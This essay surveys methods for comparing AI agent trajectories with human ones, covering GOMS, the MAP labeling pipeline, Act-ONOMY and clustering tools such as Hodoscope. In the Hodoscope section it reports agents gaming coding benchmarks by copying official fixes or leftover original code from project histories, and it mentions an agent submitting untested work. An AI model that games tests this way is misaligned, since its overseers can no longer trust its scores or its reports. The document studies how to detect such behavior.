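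Normalizing can erase differences as well as create them. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) built the same study-planning assistant in two agent frameworks, one with an OpenAI model and the other with Google's Gemini. Arigbabu translated every run into the same five planning steps, and both versions had an action entropy of 2.322 bits, or $\log_2 5$, the value for five equally frequent steps. Arigbabu warns that the identical scores do not show identical behavior.

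### One signal in 43 frameworks

A framework is the software around a model, including its tools, instructions and workflow. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 attempts by agents to fix problems in Python software, covering 126 combinations of a model with one of 43 frameworks. The frameworks had no common log format, so the researchers used 45 parsers to read the logs. They then mapped 184 action patterns to six categories: exploration, modification, testing, navigation, utility and unknown. For example, a text search with the standard command `grep` and a call to a framework's own search tool were both classified as exploration.

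With the logs in a common form, Ma and colleagues examined which behaviors were associated with success within each combination. Shorter attempts were associated with success in 111 combinations and with failure in 4. For other behaviors, the direction of the association varied more between combinations. In 47 combinations the agent solved more problems when fewer of its actions produced errors, and in 48 it solved more when more of them did. Running a test after changing the code was associated with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. The researchers suggest that in some workflows a string of errors means that the agent is stuck, while in others it means that the agent is steadily repairing its work.

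The 47 to 48 split could have arisen by chance, since a signal unrelated to success would also divide about evenly. Stronger evidence that the combinations differ is that sampling noise could not account for about 69% of the variation between them. The cause of that variation is unclear. Framework identity explained 64% of the variation in what the length of an attempt predicted, but for error rates it explained only 35.5%, barely more than the roughly 33% that randomly shuffled framework labels explained on average. The combinations also solved different sets of problems, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the reversals.

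The finding still weakens the case for comparing trajectories by matching actions. Two workers who each rerun a failing test five times match perfectly, even if one is getting closer to the fault and the other has run out of ideas.

Defenders of recorded actions can accept these criticisms and still reply that their rules are written down. Ma and colleagues checked their categories against 500 hand-labelled steps, with a kappa above 0.85, and released their code. They also repeated part of the analysis with seven other threshold settings. Four of the seven yes-or-no patterns they tested were stable, while for one pattern the share of variation beyond noise ranged from 54% to 80%. Anyone who doubts the 0.75-second rule can try half a second and see whether the gap between agents and people remains. This kind of test isn't possible when a person or a language model judges by eye that two trajectories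 are similar, because there is no threshold to vary.

The reply is a sound defense of reproducibility, but a rule that everyone can inspect may still be a bad one, and this one still leaves out the double clicks. The reply also implies that the comparison is no longer purely literal, because once `grep` and a search tool have the same label, the analyst is comparing labels from a small set that researchers chose.

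## Translating actions into a fixed vocabulary of methods

Researchers can go much further than giving `grep` and a framework's search tool the same label. They can replace each stretch of a trajectory with a name from a short list, such as "search", "edit" or "convert", written before the comparison. The same behavior then gets the same name in every trajectory and can be counted. When a labeller describes each trajectory freely, as in the study of 48 office workers, one description may read "look up the supplier" and another "find the vendor's details", and somebody has to decide afterwards whether they match. Fixing the list in advance also prevents researchers from grouping the labels after seeing who did what. However, the list can name only the methods its makers thought of.

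### Goals, operators, methods and selection rules

The idea goes back to studies of text editing in the 1970s. At Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, Card (1978), in *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems*, described how office staff corrected documents, using GOMS, a scheme he had developed with Thomas Moran and Allen Newell. GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. A goal is what the person wants to get done, an operator is an action that serves it, a method is a learned sequence of such actions, and selection rules predict which method a person will pick.

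John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, illustrate methods and selection rules with the example of deleting a phrase. One method is to mark the phrase with the mouse and press Delete once. Another is to click at the end of the phrase and press Delete once for every character. A user's selection rule might be to use the first method for any phrase longer than eight characters. The Keystroke-Level Model is simpler. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) explains that the analyst lists the key presses and mouse movements a task requires and adds up their durations, without asking what each one was for.

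GOMS analysts have always had to choose a level of abstraction. John and Kieras note that the difference between a goal and an operator is only the level of detail the analyst chooses. For example, "delete the phrase" is a goal if the analyst breaks it down into clicks and an operator otherwise.

To test the effect of this choice, Card recorded a secretary correcting an 11-page memo and described the same recording at nine levels of detail. Each correction was a single operator at the coarsest level, while the operators at the finest level were glances, bursts of typing, hand movements and several kinds of thinking. The coarsest labels accounted for everything in the recording, because even a stray pause during a correction counted as part of it. The finest labels left 78 of 581 recorded operators unaccounted for, and Card marked 71 of those "unknown".

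Card's selection rules worked well. Users reached the next correction either by stepping down line by line or by searching for a piece of text. For one user, the rule that she would search unless the target was fewer than five lines away predicted 60 of her 66 choices. Card thought such predictions were possible because the work was routine, and his users recalled their methods instead of working them out. A list of methods written in advance suits that kind of work much better than it suits an agent that invents a procedure.

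### How MAP labels a trajectory

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues published Multi-level Action Parsing (MAP) in October 2026. The example of the three saved reports roughly followed its four levels. A GOMS analyst typically writes out the procedures for a known task, whereas MAP works from recordings and uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, for some of the labels.

| Level | What the label records | Vocabulary | Who assigns it |
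|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | The input, such as a click or a shortcut | 8 labels | Fixed rules |
| Functions | What the input does: navigate, select, type, drag or run a program command | 5 labels | Fixed rules |
| Consequences | What changes on screen, and in which element | Fixed lists | Language model |
| Methods | The procedure, the item it concerns and the kind of application | 14 methods, 16 kinds of application, open wording for the item | Language model |
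| Goals | The outcome that several methods serve | Open wording | Language model |

Functions and consequences together form the second of the four levels. The rules for functions need context because the same keys can do different things. Shift+H types a capital letter in a text field, but it can jump to a heading when a screen reader is running. The researchers resolved these cases with a dictionary of about 400 shortcuts and a record of whether a screen reader was on.

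The list of methods began as free-form descriptions of a sample of trajectories, which produced 53 terms. These were merged into 13 that were used consistently across independent rounds of labelling: search, export, open, verify, edit, format, move, dismiss, convert, zoom, checkout, add and filter. The list also includes "unknown" as a fourteenth entry.

The model divides a trajectory into segments and labels each with one method, which applies to every click in the segment. In an example from the instructions, someone who has to put a cat video into a presentation goes to the right folder ("open"), copies the video ("export"), opens the presentation ("open") and pastes the video in ("add"). The model's input includes the log, the names of windows and interface elements, and the lower-level labels, but no screenshots or description of the task.

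The instructions also tell the model not to start a new segment for a correction, a retry or a check, but to label such actions with the procedure they support. Two workers can therefore have identical methods even if one of them made and repaired four mistakes.

### Sequence, pattern and effort

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compare two labelled trajectories in three ways, each scored up to 100. One of these, sequence similarity, is the percentage of positions that match after the labels are aligned in order, much as in edit distance.

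Pattern similarity ignores the overall order and counts single labels, pairs and triples. For each length, it compares the two sets of counts by their cosine:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the numbers of times that item $i$ occurs in each trajectory. Suppose a person's methods are "open, open, edit" and an agent's are "open, edit, edit". For single labels the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Each trajectory has two different pairs, of which they share one, so the cosine for pairs is 0.5. For triples it is 0. The final score is a weighted average that gives more weight to the longer runs.

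Effort similarity compares how many actions and how much time each worker spent under each label. For a label $s$, let $d_s^a$ be the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two workers' action counts, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero, and let $d_s^t$ be the same for time. Then

$$\text{effort similarity}=100\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{100}\sum_s (d_s^a+1)(d_s^t+1)\right)$$

In this formula, every label adds 1 to the sum, even when two trajectories are identical and both differences are zero. An identical pair therefore scores 90.5 with 10 labels and 60.7 with 50. Because the maximum score falls as a level uses more labels, effort scores from different levels are comparable only after the analyst divides each by the score for two people at that level.

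### How far the labels can be trusted

The researchers labelled 30 trajectories (2,342 actions) by hand and compared their labels with the pipeline's. Average agreement per trajectory ranged from 77.3% to 87.3% depending on the field and was 79.5% for methods. They did not check the rule-based labels by hand.

In 93.4% of the 136 method-level errors examined, the model and the human annotator had divided the trajectory differently. The model had moved a boundary, merged two of the annotator's segments or split one. In the other nine (6.6%), the boundaries matched but the method differed. Many of the disagreements have no right answer. For example, if someone opens the Save As window and then changes the file format, the first click could belong to "open" or to "convert".

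The model seldom confuses one method with another, which is reassuring about the vocabulary. Misplaced boundaries between segments are still a problem for a study of novelty, though. In one case, a worker opened a browser, closed it, switched to another browser and searched, and the model labelled the whole sequence "search". Merging segments like this removes the short, unusual steps that might distinguish one worker from another.

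Agreement on methods also varied, from 93.0% for the agent that used a mouse and keyboard to 82.6% for sighted people and 63.4% for agent trajectories from another dataset, AgentSynth. The data-processing inequality guarantees that relabelling cannot exaggerate a difference between groups, but only if the groups have equal error rates. With only five or ten trajectories in each group, chance could explain the gap between the agent and the sighted people. More seriously, none of the 30 trajectories came from the screen-reader agent, which provides half of the human–agent results. Two researchers practised on three of the trajectories, reaching a kappa of 0.79, and a single researcher then labelled the other 27.

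### Agents measured against the similarity among people

The trajectories come from an earlier project, *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), which recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as making a chart or adding a frying pan to a shopping cart. The project also ran agents under several conditions. The MAP study used 30 of the tasks and two of the agents, and each agent attempted each task once. The default agent had a mouse and keyboard. The "screen-reader" agent had only a keyboard, which imitated a blind user's controls, but it still received screenshots of the whole desktop.

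Both agents almost certainly ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the version dated September 29, 2025. The MAP study does not name the model, but its default agent never dragged and dropped, which matches Sonnet 4.5 and not Qwen3-VL-32B, the other model in the dataset. The agents were therefore a year old when the results appeared, and older than the model that labelled their trajectories. Newer agents may well behave differently.

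The table shows average pattern similarity, with the figure for two people from the same group as the baseline.

| Level | Two sighted people | Default agent and sighted people | Two blind people | Screen-reader agent and blind people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 | 93.8 | 88.7 |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 70.6 |

The default agent's similarity to sighted people rises from 42.8 for operations to 73.5 for methods, or from 50% of the human baseline to 96%. The other two measures also rise, sequence similarity from 66% of the baseline to 96% and effort similarity from 35% to 88%.

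The screen-reader agent does not fit the same description. Its pattern similarity to blind people falls from 88.7 to 70.7. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues still describe convergence, because similarity among blind people falls even further, which takes the agent from 95% of that baseline to 99%. This gain of about four points appears only in pattern similarity. By sequence, the agent goes from 92% of the baseline to 91%, and by effort it stays at 85%. Even its pattern similarity doesn't rise steadily as the description becomes more abstract, since it drops to 75% of the baseline at the intermediate level of functions and consequences.

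The screen-reader agent starts close to blind people because both use only a keyboard, and keyboard actions can have just two operation labels, "keypress" and "shortcut". Any two keyboard-only workers will look alike at this level. For this pair, the operation level is therefore coarser than the method level, although it is supposed to be more detailed. The two labels hide that the agent typed long commands where blind people moved through the interface, and that it almost never pressed the key that silences the screen reader, which blind people pressed 3.26 times per 100 actions.

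A score near the human baseline is also less impressive when every comparison produces one. At the method level, the screen-reader agent is about as similar to sighted people (72.2) as to blind people (70.7). "Open" and "edit" make up more than half of all methods for both sighted people and the default agent, so much of the similarity may come from two labels that nearly every office task needs. Comparing two people on different tasks would show how much of the similarity comes from these labels.

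The researchers tested how much individuality each level preserves by using a classifier to identify which of the 18 workers had produced a trajectory. The classifier was right 25.4% of the time from operations, 43.3% from functions and consequences, and 13.0% from methods, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. For the two agents alone, accuracy fell from 83.3% with functions and consequences to 20.0% with methods. Translating functions and consequences into methods therefore removes most of what makes these agents recognizable.

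Using similar methods also doesn't mean that the agent completed the task. Across all 60 tasks in the dataset, the screen-reader agent succeeded on 41.7%, while blind people succeeded on about 85%. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues saw the agent stop after finding the right document, or finish every step except pressing Save. A trajectory that lacks only the final click can match a successful one almost perfectly.

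### Goals that agents leave out

At the level of goals, 96.7% of the default agent's trajectories and 76.7% of the screen-reader agent's ended in the goal that people most often ended with on the same task. According to Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, agents tended to leave out side goals that people pursued, such as looking for help online and closing windows and tabs they no longer needed.

The counts behind this claim are less convincing than they look, because each agent produced 30 trajectories and each group of eight people produced 240. Eight people together will show more variety than one agent even if each person is no more varied than the agent. This affects the comparison of distinct goals, where the default agent had 45 compared with 86 for the sighted people, and the screen-reader agent had 35 compared with 88 for the blind people. It also affects the comparison of distinct keystrokes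 and shortcuts, where the screen-reader agent had 102 and the blind people had 225.

Goals per trajectory are a fairer measure. The screen-reader agent averaged 1.17 and people about 1.5, so the agent probably skipped things, though its many failures may partly explain the gap. The default agent pursued 45 distinct goals in 30 trajectories, an average of at least 1.5, which is no lower than people's. If it left out help-seeking and tidying up, it must have pursued other goals instead. It verified its work more often than sighted people did.

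### When a higher level shows more difference

In 23 of the 30 tasks, the trajectories of blind and sighted people were more similar when compared as methods than as operations, by 42.3 points on average. In the other seven, they were less similar. In one of those, similarity fell from 82.3 for operations to 42.1 for methods because the sighted people closed windows and checked their results, while the blind people did neither.

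Method labels draw on the names of windows and interface elements, which operation labels leave out. Suppose two people each click twice. One opens a file and then closes a pop-up, and the other opens a file and then adds a chart. Both sequences of operations are "click, click", but the first person's methods are "open, dismiss" and the second's are "open, add".

These seven tasks are good evidence that the method labels can detect differences, because a vocabulary that made everyone look alike would have raised similarity on all 30 tasks.

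### Labels for what agents write

MAP describes work at a screen. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a vocabulary that also covers an agent's written reasoning. It divides 10 broad actions, including planning, retrieving, evaluating and executing, into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. A language model picks out passages in each turn of a trajectory, labels them at all three levels and quotes the text that supports each label.

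The fine categories can capture behavior that a list of commands would miss. In one failed attempt to fix a software bug, the agent wrote that it ought to test its change, noted that it could not run the server, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues found that agents admitted a limit and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones. These are too few cases to establish a link with failure.

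People agree much less on how to label an action as the categories get finer. When two people labelled the same 90 passages, they chose the same broad action for 86%, the same sub-action for 48% and the same fine category for 30%. Three language models, tested on other passages, agreed with one another far more at the finest level, with a kappa of 0.65 against 0.27 for the two people. But each model chose the same fine category as a person only 31% to 36% of the time. The models seem to apply the categories similarly to one another but differently from people, so their agreement doesn't show that their labels are right.

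Act-ONOMY has no human reference set, and building one would probably require asking people to think aloud as they worked. Its categories come from 565 descriptions of behavior in research papers about agents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such papers may emphasize what agents are designed to do and leave out behavior that is visible only in their trajectories.

### What happens to a method that is not on the list

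The most serious objection to a fixed vocabulary is that it hides new methods. If an agent does something no person has done, the labeller still has to give it an existing name.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that, across 540 trajectories and 60,974 actions, 99.2% of the labels drawn from fixed lists were something other than "unknown". They take this as evidence that the vocabulary covers the behavior they observed. The figure shows that the model nearly always found a label, but new behavior could still have occurred, because the model was instructed to choose the closest match and to answer "unknown" only when no label applied. In the instructions' own example, copying a video to the clipboard counts as "export", which is defined as saving a separate copy to a destination. That is a sensible choice from 13 options, but it shows that a label can cover actions that don't closely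 fit its definition. Card's coarse labels accounted for every stray pause in the same way.

Results from the other datasets also suggest that high coverage does not guarantee the labels a person would choose. In AgentSynth, coverage was 99.9%, higher than in the dataset from which the researchers built the vocabulary, but agreement with the human annotator on methods was only 63.4%.

The most visible difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the people it was compared with is plausibly one that MAP's method labels leave out by design. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues noticed that Sonnet 4.5 often did a task by typing commands at the command prompt, while people went to the folder and worked from there. MAP has no method called "run a command". By its definitions, an agent that changes a file's format with a typed command has performed "convert", and so has a person who uses the Save As menu.

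The list is so short that the novelty rate for single methods is almost certain to be zero. Only 11 of the 13 named methods occur in the dataset, and if people used all 11, no agent's method could count as new.

Defenders of fixed vocabularies have three replies. One is that new approaches usually consist of familiar steps, and the order of the steps can be new even if no single label is. Eleven methods can form 1,331 different sequences of three. This reply works for an agent that verifies before it edits when everyone else edits first, but not for the typed command, which changes how a step is done without changing the order.

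The "unknown" label also helps, because labellers can use it to flag whatever does not fit, and a researcher can read those cases and extend the list. Gao and colleagues go further by having their labelling tool propose a new sub-action or fine category when none fits. They warn that a widely used vocabulary can limit how researchers describe behavior that falls outside it, and they publish numbered versions so that users know which list was used for a result. Extending the list loses some of the comparability that justified fixing it, since anyone who adds a label has to relabel the old trajectories before comparing them with new ones.

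MAP preserves the detail that method labels leave out, because it links each method to the operations, functions and consequences beneath it. An analyst can take all the segments labelled "convert" and see how each worker carried them out. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did this for three screen-reader users who converted a spreadsheet. One pressed F12 to open the Save As window directly and needed 42 actions. Another used a menu shortcut and needed 70, and the third stepped through the menu item by item and needed 100. The lower levels also capture the agents' typing. Entering text in a text area made up 27.1% of the default agent's labels at the level of functions and consequences, but 10.4% of sighted people's. The classifier's 83.3% success with agents at that level shows that the information is still there.

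An analyst still has to inspect the trajectories, however, and would naturally look where the method labels differ. If a new method is given an existing label, the labels can match and the analyst can miss it. Most labels for functions and consequences also come from closed lists, so a sufficiently unusual action could be mislabeled there too. A difference in execution also isn't necessarily a new approach, so someone has to decide, for example, whether typing a command is a different way to convert a file or just a faster one.

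A simple test could show how reliably the model uses the "unknown" label for methods missing from the list. Researchers could delete one method, such as "filter", and have the model relabel the trajectories in which people filtered something. A low rate of unknowns would be evidence that agents were using familiar methods if the model labeled those filtering segments "unknown", but not if it labeled them "search".

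## Grouping trajectories by clustering

Clustering doesn't use the list of methods. An algorithm groups trajectories, or pieces of them, by how close together they lie, and someone names the groups afterwards. If agents start doing something nobody foresaw and do it often enough, it can show up as its own group, whereas a labeller with fourteen options might have filed it under "search".

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of what a labeller can miss. A coding agent was asked to fix a known software bug, but the project's stored history contained the official fix, and the agent looked it up. When the researchers showed the command the agent had used to a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step". Once they described the trick, the same judge recognized it. This is a single case, and the judge's first answer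 was defensible, since programmers often read project histories. The agent stood out because it read the history much more often than other agents on the same benchmark, and an analyst can notice that difference without a category for copied answers.

### From records to named groups

The analyst first chooses the unit to cluster, which may be a single action, a step (an action with its result) or a whole run. This choice limits what can count as new. Clustering single actions can't detect an unusual order of familiar actions, and when whole runs are clustered, one strange action among 200 has little effect on where its run is grouped.

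Next, a model turns each unit into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. An algorithm then groups the embeddings. With k-means, the analyst sets the number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm tries to minimize the total squared distance between the items and their group's average. HDBSCAN instead forms groups from dense regions and determines the number of groups from the data. The analyst sets the minimum group size, and items outside the dense regions stay unassigned.

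Clustering groups the data first and names the groups afterward. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from a security company, describes a system that runs k-means on single steps and has a language model name each group from a few examples near its center. A more careful version starts with roughly 8 to 30 groups. A coding agent then reads examples from the center and edge of each group, splits groups that mix activities and merges groups that overlap. Each split or merge is a decision about the level of abstraction, so clustering only postpones that decision.

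Taxi assigns later steps to the existing groups, which then work like a fixed vocabulary. Plain k-means puts every new step in the nearest group, so this vocabulary has no "unknown" label. If an analyst built the groups from people's steps and then added an agent's, the agent's novelty rate would be zero no matter what the agent did.

### Six runs in a tree

Suppose four people each do a task once, an agent does it twice, and an embedding reduces each run to a single number. (Real embeddings often use thousands of numbers.) The people's runs lie at 0, 1, 2 and 13, and the agent's at 3 and 7.

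Single linkage repeatedly joins the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their nearest members. The joins form a tree. The runs at 0, 1, 2 and 3 join at height 1, the run at 7 joins them at height 4, and the run at 13 joins at height 6. To get groups, the analyst cuts the tree at some height and ignores every join above the cut.

| Cut at | Groups | Runs that stand alone | Agent's novelty rate | People new to the other three |
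|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3}, {7}, {13} | One of the agent's, one person's | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 7}, {13} | One person's | 0/2 | 1/4 |

At the lower cut, the agent has a new approach. At the higher cut, the only original worker is a person.

Raising the cut only merges groups, so it can never increase the novelty rate. Reducing the number of groups in k-means also makes the description coarser, but it can increase the rate because the algorithm regroups the runs from scratch. Suppose an agent's two runs lie at 0 and 2, and two people's runs lie at 3 and 5. With three groups, k-means puts the runs at 2 and 3 together, and the novelty rate is 1/2. With two groups, it separates 0 and 2 from 3 and 5, and the rate rises to 2/2.

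Groups also depend on which other runs are in the data. If the fourth person in the six-run example were at 11 instead of 13, a cut at 5 would put all six runs in one group, because no gap between neighbors would be larger than 4. The agent's run at 7 links the fourth person to the others. Without the agent's runs, the fourth person would be in a separate group, 9 away from the nearest colleague. So if an analyst clusters people and agents together, even the held-out human baseline can depend on what the agent did.

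### Subtracting one map from another

Hodoscope looks for behavior that is more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups may be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of files, functions and libraries. The tool embeds the summaries and places them on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbors together. It then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group $g$ among $K$ groups, the difference at a point $p$ is

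$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the estimated density of the group's actions. If one model has a density of 0.30 at some point and two others have 0.02 and 0.04, the difference is 0.27. A person then reads actions from the places where the difference is large. The reading order also favors actions far from those already read, so the reader doesn't get twenty examples of the same habit.

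With only two groups, summing the positive differences over the whole map would give the total variation distance between the two smoothed distributions, so Hodoscope is closer to that measure than to a novelty rate.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. Commit0 removes code from a software library and asks agents to rewrite it. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs, and its actions included those of the model that had looked up the official fixes. The table shows how many actions a reader would review, on average, to reach the first confirmed case of cheating.

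| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The second row is direct evidence that the level of abstraction matters, because the method without summaries did no better than random reading on SWE-bench. Clustering raw text tends to group actions by project, since two searches for a function in different programs may share few words, while their summaries are nearly the same. The evidence from Commit0 and ImpossibleBench is weaker because, without summaries, the rank varied between repeated samples by about 3 and 7 respectively, about as much as the average rank.

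Zhong and colleagues set their summaries' level of abstraction before any grouping began. They adjusted their instructions on 19 hand-picked actions until similar ones were close together. They wanted reading a file with a command and reading it in a text editor to count as similar. This makes sense for finding cheating, but it would hide an agent's preference for commands over editors, much as MAP's method labels did.

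Hodoscope discovered a flaw in the Commit0 benchmark. It highlighted a group of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through a project's history, where the benchmark had left the original code available to copy. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests there were 16 tasks, so these smaller drops may amount to two tasks each and could partly be luck.

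Commit0 was also the easiest of the three tests, because 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history. Someone reading actions at random would have found one by about the sixth. The tool was more useful on ImpossibleBench, where 1.1% of actions were confirmed cheating.

### An encoding that keeps what predicts success

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a model to find an encoding that separates successful runs from failed ones, instead of setting the level of abstraction by hand. They had three language models attempt tasks in customer service, function calling (choosing software functions and supplying their inputs) and medical diagnosis. Each model attempted each task 50 times, and the researchers kept only the tasks on which that model both succeeded and failed.

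The study embedded every action and every environment response, and compared three ways of encoding a run. The pooled version averages all the embeddings in the run, which discards their order. The clustered version replaces each step with its cluster label, using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five. In the learned version, a small neural network trained on other tasks places successful runs near each other and failed runs near each other. It then classifies a new run by the run's distance from the average success and the average failure on the same task.

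The researchers scored each version by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two successful runs have predicted chances of 0.9 and 0.4 and two failed runs have 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

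The table averages the results for the three language models, using the best pooled and the best clustered classifier in each case.

| Tasks | Pooled | Clustered | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Function calling | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.891 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.808 |

The learned version predicted success best in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a small margin. Clustering reduces thousands of numbers per step to one label, yet on two of the three benchmarks the clusters predicted success about as accurately as the pooled embeddings. Using only the count of each label was usually at least as accurate as also using sequences of up to five labels. Adding the agent's written reasoning before clustering lowered the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.852 in the one case that Gill and colleagues could test. This result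 is mildly encouraging for comparisons with people, whose logs contain no written reasoning.

The learned encoding did not generalize to new kinds of task. On a benchmark missing from its training data, it did no better than the same network before training, so it can't serve as a general measure of similarity.

It would also be a poor choice for measuring novelty, because training pulls successful runs of a task together regardless of how they succeeded. An agent's run that solved a problem in a way no person had tried could be placed near ordinary successes, while a run that took a familiar approach but failed because of a mistake at the end could be placed far from them.

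### Grouping by what happens next, and by what varies together

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) instead treated two points as close if runs tended to continue from them in the same way. They ran a security-testing agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. A language model proposed categories for the agent's actions and their results, merged categories that meant the same thing, and relabelled every run with the shorter list. An algorithm then arranged the labelled runs in a tree and merged points that were close in this sense. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram of states with a probability for each move between them.

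The diagrams show patterns that are hard to see in a single log. On one machine, after finding the decisive weakness, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The diagrams also retain enough detail to guide another model. When a program used them to suggest one next step at a time, a much smaller model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without help.

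Some of the diagrams were still too large to read, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues simplified two of them, from 57 and 41 states to 7 each. They warn that simplifying can hide important steps. In one simplified diagram, a file that the agent had to read to succeed was partly merged into a block of general exploration.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues gathered the largest collection of trajectories, 345,667 from 21 benchmarks, for *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), and analyzed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models. They analyzed features of the runs instead of clustering the runs. A language model labelled each step with Act-ONOMY categories, and the researchers turned the labels and the agents' wording into 318 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. They kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis,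 which looks for features that rise and fall together, reduced these to six traits, two in how agents act and four in how they write.

One of the traits, "planful", describes models that state their next move at almost every step. It was stronger in newer models and was the only trait that correlated positively with success (0.38). However, the labels used for the two action traits are not very reliable, with a kappa of only 0.30 on 56 steps that a person also labelled.

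Zhao and colleagues wanted to describe stable habits, and their three tests for features suit that purpose. The tests are poorly suited to finding novelty, because something an agent did brilliantly once, on one task, would fail the first test.

### Why no rule for the number of groups is neutral

The data alone do not settle how many groups there are. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have all three of the following properties, though each seems reasonable. Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged. Richness means that every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances. Consistency means that the groups stay the same if members of a group move closer together and different groups move farther apart.

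The tree of six runs shows how each obvious rule gives up one of these properties.

- Cutting at a fixed height of 5 violates scale invariance. If every distance doubles, the gap between 3 and 7 becomes 8, and the agent's second run stands alone again. Two embedding models may well use different scales, so a height that works for one can be meaningless for the other.
- Always stopping at two groups violates richness, since no set of distances could ever produce three.
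- Cutting at a quarter of the largest distance violates consistency. The largest distance is 13, so the cut is at 3.25 and the agent's run at 7 stands alone. If the fourth person moves from 13 to 19, the cut rises to 4.75 and the agent's run joins the people's. It is no longer novel because somebody else became more eccentric.

Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, reply that consistency is too strong a requirement. Moving items can change the best number of groups, for example when one group separates into two tight ones. They require the groups to stay the same only if the best number of groups stays the same, and they prove that single linkage can then have all three properties. To find the best number, they look for the point where adding one more group brings the largest proportional improvement.

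This resolves the theoretical problem but helps little in judging novelty. Their rule sorts the six runs into three groups when the fourth person is at 13 and two when that person is at 19. The revised consistency property allows this regrouping because the number of groups has changed, but whether the agent's run counts as new depends on that number.

Clustering can still be useful, but the theorem means that the analyst has to say what the groups are for. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) argues that a good clustering depends on the context and the aim, and that researchers should state which kind of group they need before choosing a method. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) adds that one data set can have several true clusterings.

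### When a rare approach looks like noise

Clustering finds unforeseen behavior only if the behavior is common enough to form a group. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct in a single run may not form a visible cluster on Hodoscope's map. Clustering could also miss an original solution that an analyst hopes to find, since it may appear in only one run.

With HDBSCAN, the minimum group size sets the threshold. When Zhong and colleagues tested it as an alternative to their own method, they used the answers to pick the best size for each benchmark. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, which someone without the answers could not have known. Even with the best size, HDBSCAN did worse than random reading on SWE-bench.

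How an analyst labels unassigned items also matters. Gill and colleagues put them all in one extra group, which is reasonable for predicting success. In a study of novelty, an agent's invention would then share a label with any person's stray step and would not count as new. Giving every unassigned item its own label would instead make every oddity count as new, including typing errors. An analyst who did this would need to compare the agent's share of unassigned items with the share for held-out people.

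### What a human reference set would require

All these studies looked only at agents, so none of them shows whether an agent's trajectories would fall into the same clusters as people's. (Some studies of mathematics do group human and model solutions together, but they use a language-model judge to do it.)

Finding groups among human trajectories would require many more people than most studies of human work have recruited. If the unit is a whole run and a group needs at least five members, a study would need about 50 people, on average, to form a group for an approach that one person in ten uses. The study by Wang and colleagues had three people per task, which is too few for any human approach to form a group.

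Repeated runs of one agent resemble one another, so 50 of them can form a dense group, while 50 people using the same general approach might be too spread out to form one. The safest procedure is probably to form the groups from people's trajectories alone, fix a distance beyond which a trajectory belongs to no group, and then add the agent's runs. Repeating the whole procedure with each person left out in turn would give a human baseline for how often a trajectory falls outside every group.

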